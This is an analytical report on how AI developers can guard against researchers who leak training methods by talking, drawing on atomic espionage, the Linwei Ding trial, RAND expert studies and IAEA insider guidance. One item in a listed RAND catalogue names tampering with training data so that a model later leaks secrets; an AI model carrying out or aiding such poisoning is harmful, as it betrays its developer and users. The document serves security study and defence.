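Kurchatov then had to hide the source from most of his colleagues, so he proposed promising lines of research and suggested ideas in seminars, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995), which summarises Holloway's book on the Soviet bomb. The physicists did the research themselves. Some assumed that another Soviet team was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition.

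A manager at an AI company who had an informant elsewhere would also have to explain where a good idea came from. But checking a tip is often much easier in AI. A team can try a new training method on a small model within days, whereas the Soviet physicists could not test a claim about plutonium until they had some.

In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union an American concept for the hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Scientists had discussed the concept at Los Alamos two years earlier. Soviet leaders responded by setting up two teams and shared Fuchs's information with only one of them. The design they tested first, in August 1953, came from Andrei Sakharov, who was on the team that had not seen the intelligence. This is close to a controlled experiment on the value of a leak, but it is a single comparison between different groups of people, and the leak had prompted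 the Soviet Union to set up both teams.

### How much time did Fuchs save?

Most estimates of the time that spying saved on the first Soviet bomb fall between six months and two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put it at one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) quotes Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, as saying decades later that information from spies like Fuchs saved "maybe one or two years at most". History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years.

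Holloway thinks Soviet physicists were good enough to have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. In the 2018 interview, he did not estimate how much time it saved. Wellerstein, another historian, considers the saving very hard to quantify in *Why spy?* (2015) because the Soviet teams redid all the work independently.

The estimates differ because each depends on a guess about what would have happened without the leak. A leaked design speeds up a bomb only if the design would otherwise have caused the delay. Suppose the plutonium was going to be ready in mid-1949 with or without the leak. If Soviet designers working alone would have finished in mid-1951, the leak saved two years. If they would have finished at the end of 1949, it saved six months, and if in 1948, it saved nothing. Historians know when the plutonium was ready, but they can only guess when the designers would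 have finished alone.

Forecasts made at the time don't settle how much leaks sped up the Soviet bomb. History Today notes that in 1946 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb some time between 1950 and 1953. The actual test came about four months before that period began and more than four years before it ended.

Some of the people making these claims also had reputations to protect. In the 1990s, former Soviet intelligence officers said the bomb had succeeded because of their information. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. They admitted the intelligence had helped them avoid wrong approaches, but said it left many questions for them to answer.

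None of these figures carries over directly to AI. Fuchs's description did little to relieve the shortage of uranium, one of the programme's main problems, while a training method can relieve an AI developer's main shortage, computing power. But the Soviet Union had no published American bomb design to learn from, whereas an AI developer can study its rivals' products and papers. One or two years is also a very long time in AI, where a major secret may save a well-funded rival a few months.

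### How investigators found the atomic spies

Fuchs confessed more than eight years after his first reported handover. Wellerstein points out that the security staff at Los Alamos listened to phone calls and read mail but caught no spies there.

In 1949 American codebreakers deciphered wartime messages from the Soviet embassy in New York to Moscow and found a report by Fuchs on work at Los Alamos, according to The Scientist's *The Fuchs Case*. The American and British governments did not want to reveal that they had broken the code, so they needed him to confess, and prosecutors never mentioned the messages. By the time Fuchs confessed, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

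Ted Hall, who was 19 when he decided to give the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, was never charged. By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what he had done. But Hall and Fuchs had used different couriers, so the confession of Fuchs's courier was no use against Hall. The authorities settled for keeping Hall away from weapons work. His spying became public only two years before he died.

There may have been others. Los Alamos National Laboratory published *Oscar Seborer*, research on another wartime figure, 75 years after the war ended. Historians disagree about whether a spy code-named "Perseus" existed.

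### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Prosecutors showed this at trial, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The secrets concerned the machines that train models, so even this case reveals little about leaks of training methods.

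While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai sponsored by the Chinese government. According to an earlier Justice Department statement, such programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring knowledge and research from abroad. A researcher could therefore earn those rewards by sharing what they know, without copying any files.

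Ding was an active insider because he secretly copied files, and the copying left evidence. According to the March 2024 indictment, Google learned in late December 2023 that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google then searched his past network activity and found uploads going back to May 2022. That search would have found nothing if Ding had only described Google's systems to his investors.

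In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

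The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Reports disagree about the fine, which was $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

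It is unclear whether anyone gained much from the documents. Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has reason to play down the theft, but the claim is consistent with the judge calling it feeble.

The case is also a poor guide to how a court would treat a researcher who only talked. The jurors had over 100 Google documents to examine. Without documents, prosecutors would first have to prove what the researcher said, and then that it was a secret. Judging by the cases of Fuchs and Hall, they might well need a confession or a witness from the side that received the information.

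### Why the record favours people who took files

People who took files are probably over-represented among known leakers because copying files, unlike talking, usually leaves logs.

Suppose investigators know of ten people who copied files and two who only talked. If they catch half of all copiers, there were about 20 copiers in total. The total number of talkers can't be estimated this way because nobody knows what share of them get caught.

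| Share of talkers caught | Talkers implied by two known cases | Talkers as a share of all leakers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4 | 17% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 50 | 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 400 | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but every row fits the same 12 known cases. Counting cases therefore can't show whether talking is rarer than copying.

Even when a leaker is caught, the case may not enter the public record. The FBI suspected Hall for decades without charging him. A company that suspects an employee of leaking may prefer to dismiss them quietly, since a lawsuit would publicize the leak and might require the company to describe its secret in court.

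The known cases leave out most of the people who leak, and they probably also make a typical leak look more harmful than it is. Fuchs is famous because he gave away the design of an atomic bomb, whereas historians have little reason to record a remark that saves a rival two weeks of experiments.

The same gap appears in the catalogue of attack methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compiled for RAND. Its only example of the risk from former employees is Ding, who copied the files while he still worked at Google. It gives no real case of elicitation, in which someone draws information out of an employee through seemingly innocent conversation. Its examples of bribery and willing cooperation are people who spied on the American government and military.

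Experiments can avoid the selection effect, because the researchers record every attempt. The RAND report cites tests from 2016 at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts. An AI developer could run a similar test of how readily its staff answer a stranger's questions, but this would measure carelessness, not how many employees would knowingly help a rival.

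### RAND's expert study

With so few cases available, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned to experts. Twenty people took part in a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten who submitted their answers separately. Two weeks beforehand, RAND asked the participants to rate how feasible various attack methods were and how well various defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked for comments on a draft from reviewers, including people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

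The resulting list has 44 attack methods, of which 38 come from RAND's earlier report on model weights. The six new ones are:

- information that former employees take with them
- elicitation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

The participants consistently ranked human intelligence, meaning spying through people, as the most serious category of threat. They also thought even the weakest grade of attacker, OC1, could exploit former employees. RAND defines OC1 as roughly one person with some expertise, a few days and a budget of up to $1,000.

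This ranking is only partly about passive insiders. The report explains the experts' concern by describing unwitting insiders, employees who inadvertently give away information in casual conversation or at conferences. Employees who knowingly help an attacker belong under "bribes and cooperation", one of the methods carried over from the report on weights. The top-ranked category includes both groups, so the study doesn't show how worried the experts were about each.

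The ratings also measure whether an attack is possible, not how often it happens. Each expert gave a yes-or-no answer for each method, and RAND combined the answers into a score from one to five. A high score means that many experts thought the attack could work. All twenty could be right even if no researcher had ever carried out the attack.

The choice of experts matters too. Only three of the twenty specialised in attacks through human intelligence. Participants' backgrounds clearly influenced some of their answers: most of those from the intelligence community considered advanced physical protection essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that it was worth the cost. The three specialists could not have produced such broad agreement about human intelligence on their own, but they may have persuaded others during the discussions.

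The panel had only one expert in AI research, which was a serious gap because AI researchers know best what they and their colleagues tell friends at other companies. An anonymous survey of researchers might reveal more about everyday leaks than another panel of security experts, although few people would admit to passing secrets deliberately.

A second group of experts set different priorities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society where progress would do most for AI security. The ten areas they ranked as most important include tamper-proof hardware for model weights and a national strategy to deter theft by states. None is specifically about staff, though vetting people for access to sensitive AI appears elsewhere in the paper.

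The two results are compatible. A threat can be serious even if additional money would be better spent elsewhere, and Gekker and colleagues were considering all of AI security, including attacks by AI systems. The two papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent. Some of the other authors work for companies that could profit from the recommendations, which the paper discloses.

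### How often do researchers leak by talking?

Nobody knows how often AI researchers knowingly pass on secrets in conversation. Scientists in a closely guarded weapons programme did leak, at least one of them for years, so it would be unwise to assume that AI researchers never do. But the atomic spies acted during a world war and its aftermath, Fuchs out of communist conviction. We can't infer from their example what share of today's AI researchers would leak for money, friendship or a better job.

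A lack of public cases would not be very reassuring, because it is good evidence of loyal staff only at a company that is good at catching people who talk. The AI 2027 security forecast assumed that about five of the 1,000 employees with broad access at a leading developer were leaking. If all five leak only by talking, and each has a 2% chance of being caught, there is a 90% chance that none is caught. If each had a 50% chance of being caught, that figure would fall to 3%.

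For the same reason, a clean record doesn't support the forecast's figure of 0.5%. A clean record would be almost as likely if five people had talked undetected as if nobody had talked.

Developers could improve on this by sharing what they know about suspected leaks, including those they couldn't prove. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked better sharing of information and incidents as the second most important priority in AI security. Pooled records would still miss leaks that no company suspected, but they would include cases like Hall's, in which investigators had a good idea of what had happened but never took anyone to court.

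## Does nuclear guidance on passive insiders apply to AI developers?

Nuclear guidance applies fairly well to a researcher who tells an attacker how a developer guards its model weights, because the attacker still has to break in and take them. It applies much less well to a researcher who explains a training method, because the recipient may not need anything else. The IAEA wrote its guide on insiders for sites where attackers want to remove nuclear material or cause a dangerous release of radiation. An AI developer should check which of the guide's assumptions still hold before adopting it.

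### Information as a means to an attack

Under the IAEA's definition, a passive insider provides information "to be used in performing a malicious act". The guide covers two kinds of act, the unauthorised removal of nuclear material and sabotage. This definition makes sense at a nuclear site, because attackers who get a floor plan from an employee still have to get past the guards before they can steal material or sabotage the site.

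An AI developer is in much the same position as a nuclear facility if a researcher reveals which servers hold the weights, because the thief still has to copy the weights. But if the researcher describes an unpublished training method, the recipient can try it on its own computers the next day. The theft is complete when the conversation ends, so the developer has no later chance to stop it.

Nuclear secrets can also be valuable in themselves, like the bomb design that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a rival AI developer usually has computing power already.

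The IAEA lists sensitive information among the things an insider might steal, so an AI developer could name a training method as a target without departing from the guide. But the agency describes theft as "unauthorized removal", either all at once or in small amounts over time. That description is hard to apply to a researcher who remembers a method, because the researcher hasn't removed anything.

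Treating information as the target also blurs the line between passive and active insiders. A passive insider helps with somebody else's malicious act. If telling a rival about a training method is itself the malicious act, the researcher who does it is arguably an active, non-violent insider. A developer that copied the IAEA's definitions word for word might overlook this researcher, because its staff would be watching for people who help with break-ins or copy files. It would do better to state that knowingly disclosing a secret counts as an insider threat, even if nobody breaks in.

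### Fear of identification

The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop if identification becomes likely. It recommends that nuclear sites record who has looked at sensitive information, and these records can give investigators a short list of suspects after an attack that relied on inside knowledge. A worker who is thinking of describing the alarm system therefore has to consider the risk of being identified.

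A leaked training method may never cause an incident to investigate. If a rival uses it to improve its next model, the improvement may not raise suspicion, because most new models improve and the rival can credit its own researchers. Even if the developer recognises its method, it may struggle to identify who leaked it, because several hundred people may have learned it at work.

The IAEA also points out that repeating an action makes detection more likely. If each conversation has a 1% chance of exposing a researcher, 50 conversations have about a 40% chance. Someone who steals nuclear material in tiny amounts has to keep going back, but a researcher can explain a method in a single call. Fear of identification should therefore discourage long-term informants more than people who talk once.

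Even a single conversation could expose a researcher in ways they can't control, as codebreaking exposed Fuchs. Some researchers might refuse to talk for that reason alone.

A developer would struggle to test how well this deterrent works. The IAEA defines success against active insiders as the response force permanently stopping a violent insider, or somebody identifying a non-violent one. It offers no equivalent definition for passive insiders, and it accepts that preventive measures in general are hard to evaluate quantitatively.

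### When the developer finds out

According to the IAEA, the response to a passive insider should depend on whether the insider is detected when obtaining the information, when passing it on, or at the end of an investigation, but it doesn't explain what to do in each case. The distinction makes sense at a nuclear site because attackers need time to turn information into an attack. If the site learns of the leak before the attack, it can change the guards' routines or reschedule a shipment.

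The table applies the same three points in time to an AI developer.

| When the developer finds out | Leaked security detail | Leaked training method |
|---|---|---|
| While the researcher is obtaining it | Withdraw access and ask why the researcher wanted it | The same, if the method lies outside the researcher's own work |
| As the researcher passes it on | Change whatever the detail describes and watch the system concerned | Prevent further conversations |
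| After an investigation | Make the same changes, if no theft has happened yet | Estimate what the recipient gained and consider legal action |

A developer will seldom find out early that a researcher is leaking a training method. The IAEA treats an employee's attempts to get alarm plans that the job doesn't require as a possible sign of preparation. But a researcher usually learns a method by working on it, and may have invented it, so having obtained it isn't suspicious. The developer's staff are also unlikely to overhear the conversation in which the researcher reveals it.

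That leaves the investigation, which can't start until somebody has a reason for suspicion. The IAEA warns that if nobody identifies an insider at the time, they may be hard to tell apart from other staff later. By the time investigators find the insider, the rival may have trained a model with the method.

Discovering a leak late is still useful, because it can stop an informant from passing on the next secret. It can also help the developer decide whether to keep restricting the leaked method internally. The developer still has reason to do so if only one rival knows the method, but once most rivals know it, the restrictions only slow down the developer's own staff.

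### Stock-taking

Nuclear sites keep precise records of how much material they hold and where, and they periodically measure what is actually there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

A site that starts with 100 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 20 and ships 30 should have 90 left. If it measures 89.6, 0.4 kilograms are unaccounted for. The cause may be measurement error, but if the difference is too large for that, the site has reason to look for a thief.

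No such calculation works for information. StJohn-Green's *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security* points out that stealing information does not require removing it. A developer with 500 research documents on Monday still has 500 on Friday, even if an employee has memorised the best one. A thief who copies model weights also leaves the original in place, but the copy has to go out through a network or on a storage device, so the developer can measure what goes out.

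Stock-taking at a nuclear site detects a passive insider only indirectly. It reveals the theft that the insider helped with, which gives investigators a reason to ask who talked. When a training method leaks, the developer gets no such signal.

The nearest substitute is to study rivals' papers and products for signs of the developer's own methods. Such signs are weak evidence of a leak, because several teams often have the same good idea. A shared mistake would be stronger evidence. For example, if a rival's published code contained the same pointless setting that the developer had accidentally left in its own, independent discovery would be a less likely explanation.

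### Who needs to know

The IAEA wants sites to give sensitive information only to people who need it and to let as few people as possible into protected areas. A nuclear plant can do this with little loss of output. Its reactor operators, for example, can produce just as much electricity without knowing when the guards change shifts.

Research is different because it is hard to tell in advance who will need an idea. Someone who works on training data may solve a problem for the team that works on architecture, but only if they hear about it. The IAEA's draft guide *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025) acknowledges that people may see the "need to know" principle as incompatible with sharing information for innovation. The guide leaves each organisation to balance the risks.

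The draft also supports sharing on safety grounds, because withholding design information can introduce engineering faults. Under the draft, people responsible for a facility's design and safe operation should know about all sensitive information relevant to their work, if this reduces the risk of a security event. The same reasoning would apply to staff who test AI models for dangerous behaviour, since judging what could go wrong may require knowing how the developer trained the model.

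The risk of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret. The AI 2027 security forecast assumed that about 0.5% of employees with broad access were leaking. The table shows the chance, at that rate, that at least one person who knows a given secret is a leaker.

| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one is leaking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 20 | 10% |

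If a developer cut the group from 1,000 people to 200, it would disrupt a lot of research, and the 200 would still more likely than not include a leaker. A nuclear site can often limit knowledge of a security detail to 20 people without this disruption. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leak, so a developer that chose its most trustworthy staff would face a lower risk.

An AI developer can follow the nuclear rule much more closely for security details, because few researchers need to know the alarm settings or the list of unfixed flaws to do their work.

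### What carries over

#### Pairing targets with insiders

The IAEA recommends pairing each target with a particular kind of insider. The nuclear site then lists the actions this insider would have to take and the protections they would encounter. An AI developer can use this method without changes, as long as it includes knowledge among its targets.

| Target | Insider | What the insider could reveal | What would still protect the target |
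|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of an unreleased model | Infrastructure engineer | Where the copies are and who can reach them | Limits on outgoing data and approval by a second person |
| Unfixed security flaws | Member of the security team | Which flaws remain open | Quick repairs and independent layers of defence |
| New post-training method | Researcher who helped develop it | The whole method | Nothing, once the researcher decides to talk |
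| Results of failed experiments | Researcher on a neighbouring team | The main lessons | Limits on what the teams share with each other |

The exercise is most useful when it shows that a secret has no protection. A developer that sees "nothing" beside its best new method knows that keeping the method secret depends entirely on the people who know it, and that buying more monitoring software won't change this.

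#### Dividing what people know

The IAEA asks sites to divide physical areas, duties, working time and information so that no single insider has enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act.

Of the nuclear measures, dividing information applies best to AI developers. RAND likewise recommends sharing sensitive AI research only with the teams that need it. Dividing duties can help too, if the people who choose the training data don't also need to know every setting of the training run. Separate work areas make it harder to overhear other teams. Time limits on access help least, because researchers still remember the method after their access ends.

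The IAEA's advice assumes that an attacker needs several pieces of information, so withholding one prevents the attack. This is true of a training pipeline, because a person who knows only the data mix can't explain the rest. But nobody can usefully divide a one-sentence finding like Chinchilla's.

Several informants could also each supply a piece. The IAEA's draft warns that individually harmless documents can become sensitive if together they give an attacker more context. StJohn-Green adds that large language models make it easier to reconstruct a secret from scattered fragments. A developer should therefore consider what a recipient could work out from two or three partial accounts, not just from one.

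#### Checking people more than once

Nuclear sites check people's trustworthiness before hiring them, and the IAEA wants sites to repeat the checks because debts, grievances and other pressures can develop later. Staff with more access and authority, such as network administrators, should face more frequent and thorough checks than staff with less, such as people who work in human resources.

AI developers can use the same principle, but they should also grade the checks by what people know. A senior researcher might have no special permissions on any computer system but could still describe every important method of the past two years. A scheme based only on permissions would give that person some of the lightest checks.

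The checks the IAEA describes can include financial records, medical records and colleagues' observations, though the agency notes that national laws may restrict them. It also suggests offering help to employees with financial, medical or psychological problems. Offering help needs no special legal powers, and an employee who can get help with a debt has less reason to sell information.

#### Planning for attackers who already know

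The American rule already assumes that attackers know which equipment to target. An AI developer can likewise assume that attackers know its security architecture, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Planning for training methods on the same basis would mean assuming that rivals will learn each secret after a certain time. Suppose a company needs a new method to stay exclusive for 12 months to recover its costs. If it has to assume a leak after three months, it should either find another way to recover them or restrict the method much more tightly than its other secrets. Planning this way keeps the company from depending on a secret it may not be able to keep, though it doesn't prevent a leak.

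### The IAEA's guidance on information

The IAEA's guide on protecting information, *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), might seem a better fit than its guide on insiders. It helps states identify, classify and protect sensitive information about nuclear security. The 2025 draft would replace it.

StJohn-Green criticises the 2015 guide for treating information much like nuclear material. Under that approach, a secret is considered secure as long as the document stays in the safe. If the document goes missing, the site investigates and tries to get it back, but it has little guidance on what the loss means if somebody has made a copy.

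In the draft, the IAEA separates information, which includes ideas and thoughts, from the "information objects" that record it, such as documents and files. It warns that people may share sensitive information in casual conversation without understanding its value, and concedes that conventional security measures generally work only on objects, equipment and individuals. It still recommends general measures such as training, even where technical ones might not be effective. This advice is sensible for unwitting insiders, but a passive insider already knows that the information is secret.

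The draft's advice on judging the value of information applies well to AI developers. The IAEA observes that an operator may see little value in a detail that an attacker would find very useful, and recommends protecting information according to the most serious harm it could cause. AI developers could follow this advice with the results of failed experiments, which a team may consider worthless once it has moved on.

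However, the IAEA excludes information that matters only to an organisation's operations or finances, which would rule out many training methods. In the draft's examples, designs for new reactors can be sensitive because they could help someone to attack a reactor, not because a competitor could build one.

One exception is information that would help someone make an improvised nuclear device. Such information is dangerous because of what the recipient could build, which makes it more like a leaked AI method. The draft's sample classification scheme also counts damage to national economic and commercial interests as a reason for secrecy. A government could therefore use the scheme to classify AI methods, though it would have to write its own rules on what to include.

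Another reason the draft is less suitable for AI developers is that it gives more weight to the accuracy and availability of information. StJohn-Green praises this change on the grounds that attackers want information to learn a facility's weaknesses or mislead the people and machines that run it, rather than for its own sake. That is a good reason for the change at a power plant, where a false sensor reading could cause an accident. But a rival that wants a training method wants the information itself, so an AI developer still has to put confidentiality first for its methods.

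### American law on weapon design

American law on nuclear weapon design is a closer parallel to the case of a researcher who gives away a method. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it with a revised definition. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material used in them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the information.

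The government interprets the law to mean that such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone who has never worked for the government, which is why people call it "born secret". The law covers the information itself as well as documents that contain it, so telling somebody is enough to break the law. Anyone who does so intending to injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign country can get life in prison.

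An equivalent law for AI would settle whether a researcher who only shares information has done more than assist an attack. It would also cover secrets from a private company's own research, which ordinary American classification usually can't cover because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

It would be much harder to decide what such a law should cover. A bomb design has few other uses, while a method for training a language model may also improve translation software and medical research. Physicists who design weapons mostly work for the government or its contractors and have security clearances. AI researchers work for private companies and universities in many countries, and often publish their results.

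Independent discovery would cause even more trouble. In 1979 the US government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop it from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, written without access to classified documents. A federal judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the Constitution allows such restrictions on privately developed ideas. Rival AI teams often reach the same idea within months of each other, so a "born secret" rule for AI would produce many such disputes.

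AI developers rely mainly on trade secret law, which avoids that problem because it lets rivals use methods they discover independently. But neither law makes it easier to prove what someone said in a private conversation.

### What a private developer lacks

The IAEA makes the state, rather than the nuclear plant, responsible for describing which insiders to expect and deciding who needs a trustworthiness check. In the United States, the NRC bases the restricted details of its design basis threat largely on intelligence, and shares them with people who have clearance and a need to know. In April 2003, it also ordered more thorough screening of plant employees, both at hiring and afterwards.

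AI developers have had much less help of this kind. For the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Some said that government information is not always relevant or specific enough to act on, and that companies must deal with a confusing number of agencies. The report recommends that the federal government give AI developers a single point of contact, share classified intelligence faster and put more effort into collecting intelligence on threats to these companies.

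They also propose that the government help vet AI employees, as it already does for transport workers. An employer can check a candidate's references and criminal record, but it can't ask an intelligence service whether the candidate has been meeting a foreign agent. However, Mitch and colleagues caution that sending a security team more information than it can process could hide important warnings.

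Developers also lack agreed rules on what employees should keep to themselves. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures for protecting weights, from SL2 to SL4, with five existing sets of security standards and guidelines. They found no explicit standard for deciding which details of the weight security system are sensitive, or for prioritising leak prevention over an organisation's other goals. Each developer has had to decide for itself what counts as a leak, even for security details, where the nuclear approach fits best.

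Somebody also has to enforce a design basis threat. Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches. They expect government-enforced standards to protect best against attacks by states and to burden the industry most, and voluntary cooperation to provide the least security and impose the least burden. They also warn that government rules can lead companies to do the minimum needed to pass an inspection. Rules on insider threats seem especially prone to this, because it is easy to record that every researcher has completed a training course and very hard to tell whether any of them are leaking information.

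### An illustrative clause

A design basis threat for an AI developer could include the following clause on passive insiders. The wording is illustrative and does not come from any regulator or published standard.

> Attackers may have help from one or more passive insiders, including researchers, who knowingly disclose anything they have learned at work but do not copy files or help in any other way. If the information itself is valuable, such as an unpublished training method, the disclosure alone may complete the theft, and the developer may never detect it. Attackers who seek the model weights already know the developer's security architecture in detail, except for its current keys and passwords.

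The phrase "one or more" leaves the number of insiders open, as the American nuclear rule does. A restricted supplement could give a specific number and describe the recipients the developer should expect. The NRC uses a similar arrangement, so it can update the details without changing the public rule, as long as the updates stay within that rule's scope.

The clause omits fear of identification because a developer should not rely on that fear. It also omits the NRC's requirement to defend "with high assurance". A developer could reasonably promise that for its weights, since it can test its defences against a team that knows how they work, but no developer could promise it for a method that a researcher can explain in conversation. A more realistic requirement for methods would be to limit how much any one person can give away.

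## What can stop a researcher who only talks?

No security measure can make a researcher forget a secret, but a developer can limit how much each researcher learns, make secret contact with outsiders riskier, or improve its chances of tracing a leak. RAND's insight security levels (ISL) include measures for all three purposes. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it, and ISL1 is mostly ordinary computer security.

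### Which measures act on talking?

The table lists the main measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add from ISL2 upwards. They don't sort the measures by whether they stop copying or talking, so the third column is a judgement based on how each measure works.

| Level | Measure | Acts on | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing | Both | Nobody can copy or describe what they never learned |
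| ISL2 | Security training | Talking, mainly by unwitting insiders | Staff learn that outsiders may want what they know |
| ISL2 | Exit procedures | Mostly copying | Leavers lose their access and hand back devices, and the company reminds them of their duty of secrecy |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments | Both | Named lists and technical controls determine who learns what |
| ISL3 | Behaviour monitoring | Mostly copying | Software looks for unusual use of company systems |
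| ISL3 | Data-loss prevention | Copying | Software blocks protected files on their way out |
| ISL4 | Deliberately varied false details | Both, after the leak | A detail that surfaces outside points to whoever received it |
| ISL4 | Reporting of relationships | Mostly talking | The company learns who might persuade or pressure a researcher |
| ISL4 | Approval for foreign travel | Mostly talking | A foreign service has fewer chances to meet a researcher |
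| ISL5 | Cleared staff only | Both | Investigators look for reasons why someone might leak |
| ISL5 | No work across top compartments | Both | Each person knows the secrets of only one compartment |

Software can enforce most of the measures against copying. To limit what its researchers say, a developer has to keep them from learning things or make rules about their private lives, and it is much harder to get staff to accept either.

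### One request at four levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show what each level changes by following one request at their fictional company, in which a data researcher asks about another team's training recipe.

At ISL2, the researcher asks her manager, who asks the head of the other team. The team head sends only a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data, because that is all the researcher needs. She can't leak the recipe, since she has never seen it. This puts little burden on the company, but it relies on managers' judgement and on colleagues not explaining the rest to her in conversation.

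At ISL3, each compartment has a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents, a list of the people allowed in and its own non-disclosure agreement. If someone in another compartment needs to know about the training recipe, somebody inside the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer. The monitoring system raises an alert if the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. An employee who asks for material from one compartment after another leaves a record of those requests. This helps against an informant who has been told what to collect, but not against a researcher who passes on only her own team's work, because she doesn't need to ask anyone for it.

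At ISL4, two people have to approve the transfer, each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the summary carries a marker unique to its recipient. No single insider, even one planted by a foreign state, should be able to collect all of the developer's methods.

At ISL5, the researcher doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Her request goes through administrative staff who aren't allowed to see technical content. Two researchers write the summary inside a secure facility, a security officer reviews it, and it travels on a storage device under a two-person rule. People in the most sensitive compartments work in only one at a time, and may face a cooling-off period before moving to another. They will still remember the old compartment's methods, so the delay only gives those methods time to go out of date.

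Even at ISL5, a member of the recipe team can describe the recipe to an outsider. The higher levels reduce how many people can do that and how much each of them knows.

### Monitoring staff

Data-loss prevention software monitors the channels through which files leave a company and blocks or quarantines protected material. A developer at ISL3 also restricts screenshots and bans personal devices from AI research. These measures don't stop a researcher from explaining a method from memory.

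Behaviour monitoring is slightly more useful against a passive insider. The software learns how each employee normally uses the company's systems and raises an alert when that changes, such as when someone starts opening another team's files. At ISL4, a security team also looks at building-entry logs, travel to high-risk places, unusual meetings, and the content of communications. The team might then notice a researcher who discusses secrets over a company account, but not one who does so at a friend's house.

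False alarms are a serious problem because leakers are rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees with broad access and five of them are leaking, as the AI 2027 security forecast assumed. If the monitoring wrongly flags 5% of the innocent employees, that is about 50 people. If all five leakers copy files, the monitoring might catch four, giving investigators 54 suspects. If all five only talk, it might catch one, and 50 of the 51 suspects would be innocent. These detection rates are invented, but monitoring that rarely detects talkers will produce mostly false alarms when leakers only talk. Treating so many loyal employees as suspects could also create grievances that lead some of them to leak.

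### False details that identify a leaker

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include "canary traps" at ISL4. The developer gives people slightly different versions of the same sensitive material, such as a training recipe with altered settings, and watches for any of them to appear outside.

If five details in a file each come in two versions, there are 32 possible copies, enough to give each of 20 people a unique one. A stolen file would contain all five details and identify one person. Someone speaking from memory might mention only two, which would leave about five suspects. Someone who explained the general idea without mentioning any of the details would reveal nothing about their identity.

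The developer also has to see the leaked version. A newspaper may print a secret document it obtains, but a rival has no reason to publish the settings it uses. False details can also mislead a team inside the company, which may waste an expensive run training a model with the wrong setting. The developer can therefore safely vary only details that make little difference, which are the ones a talker is least likely to mention.

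The trap may be more useful as a deterrent, because a researcher who knows that some details are traps can't be sure which ones are safe to repeat.

### Relationships and travel

From ISL4, staff with access to the most sensitive secrets must report any relationship that could create a conflict of interest or expose them to coercion, and they need approval for foreign travel. At ISL5, the company may forbid some trips, require staff to live at or next to the site, and ban discussion of secrets outside approved rooms, even in private.

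A willing informant will leave the most important name off a list of relationships. The disclosure rule is more useful to a researcher who has come under pressure and wants help, or who doesn't realise that a new friend has ties to an intelligence service. It also gives the company a violation it can prove, because it is much easier to show that an employee hid a relationship than to show what the two people said to each other.

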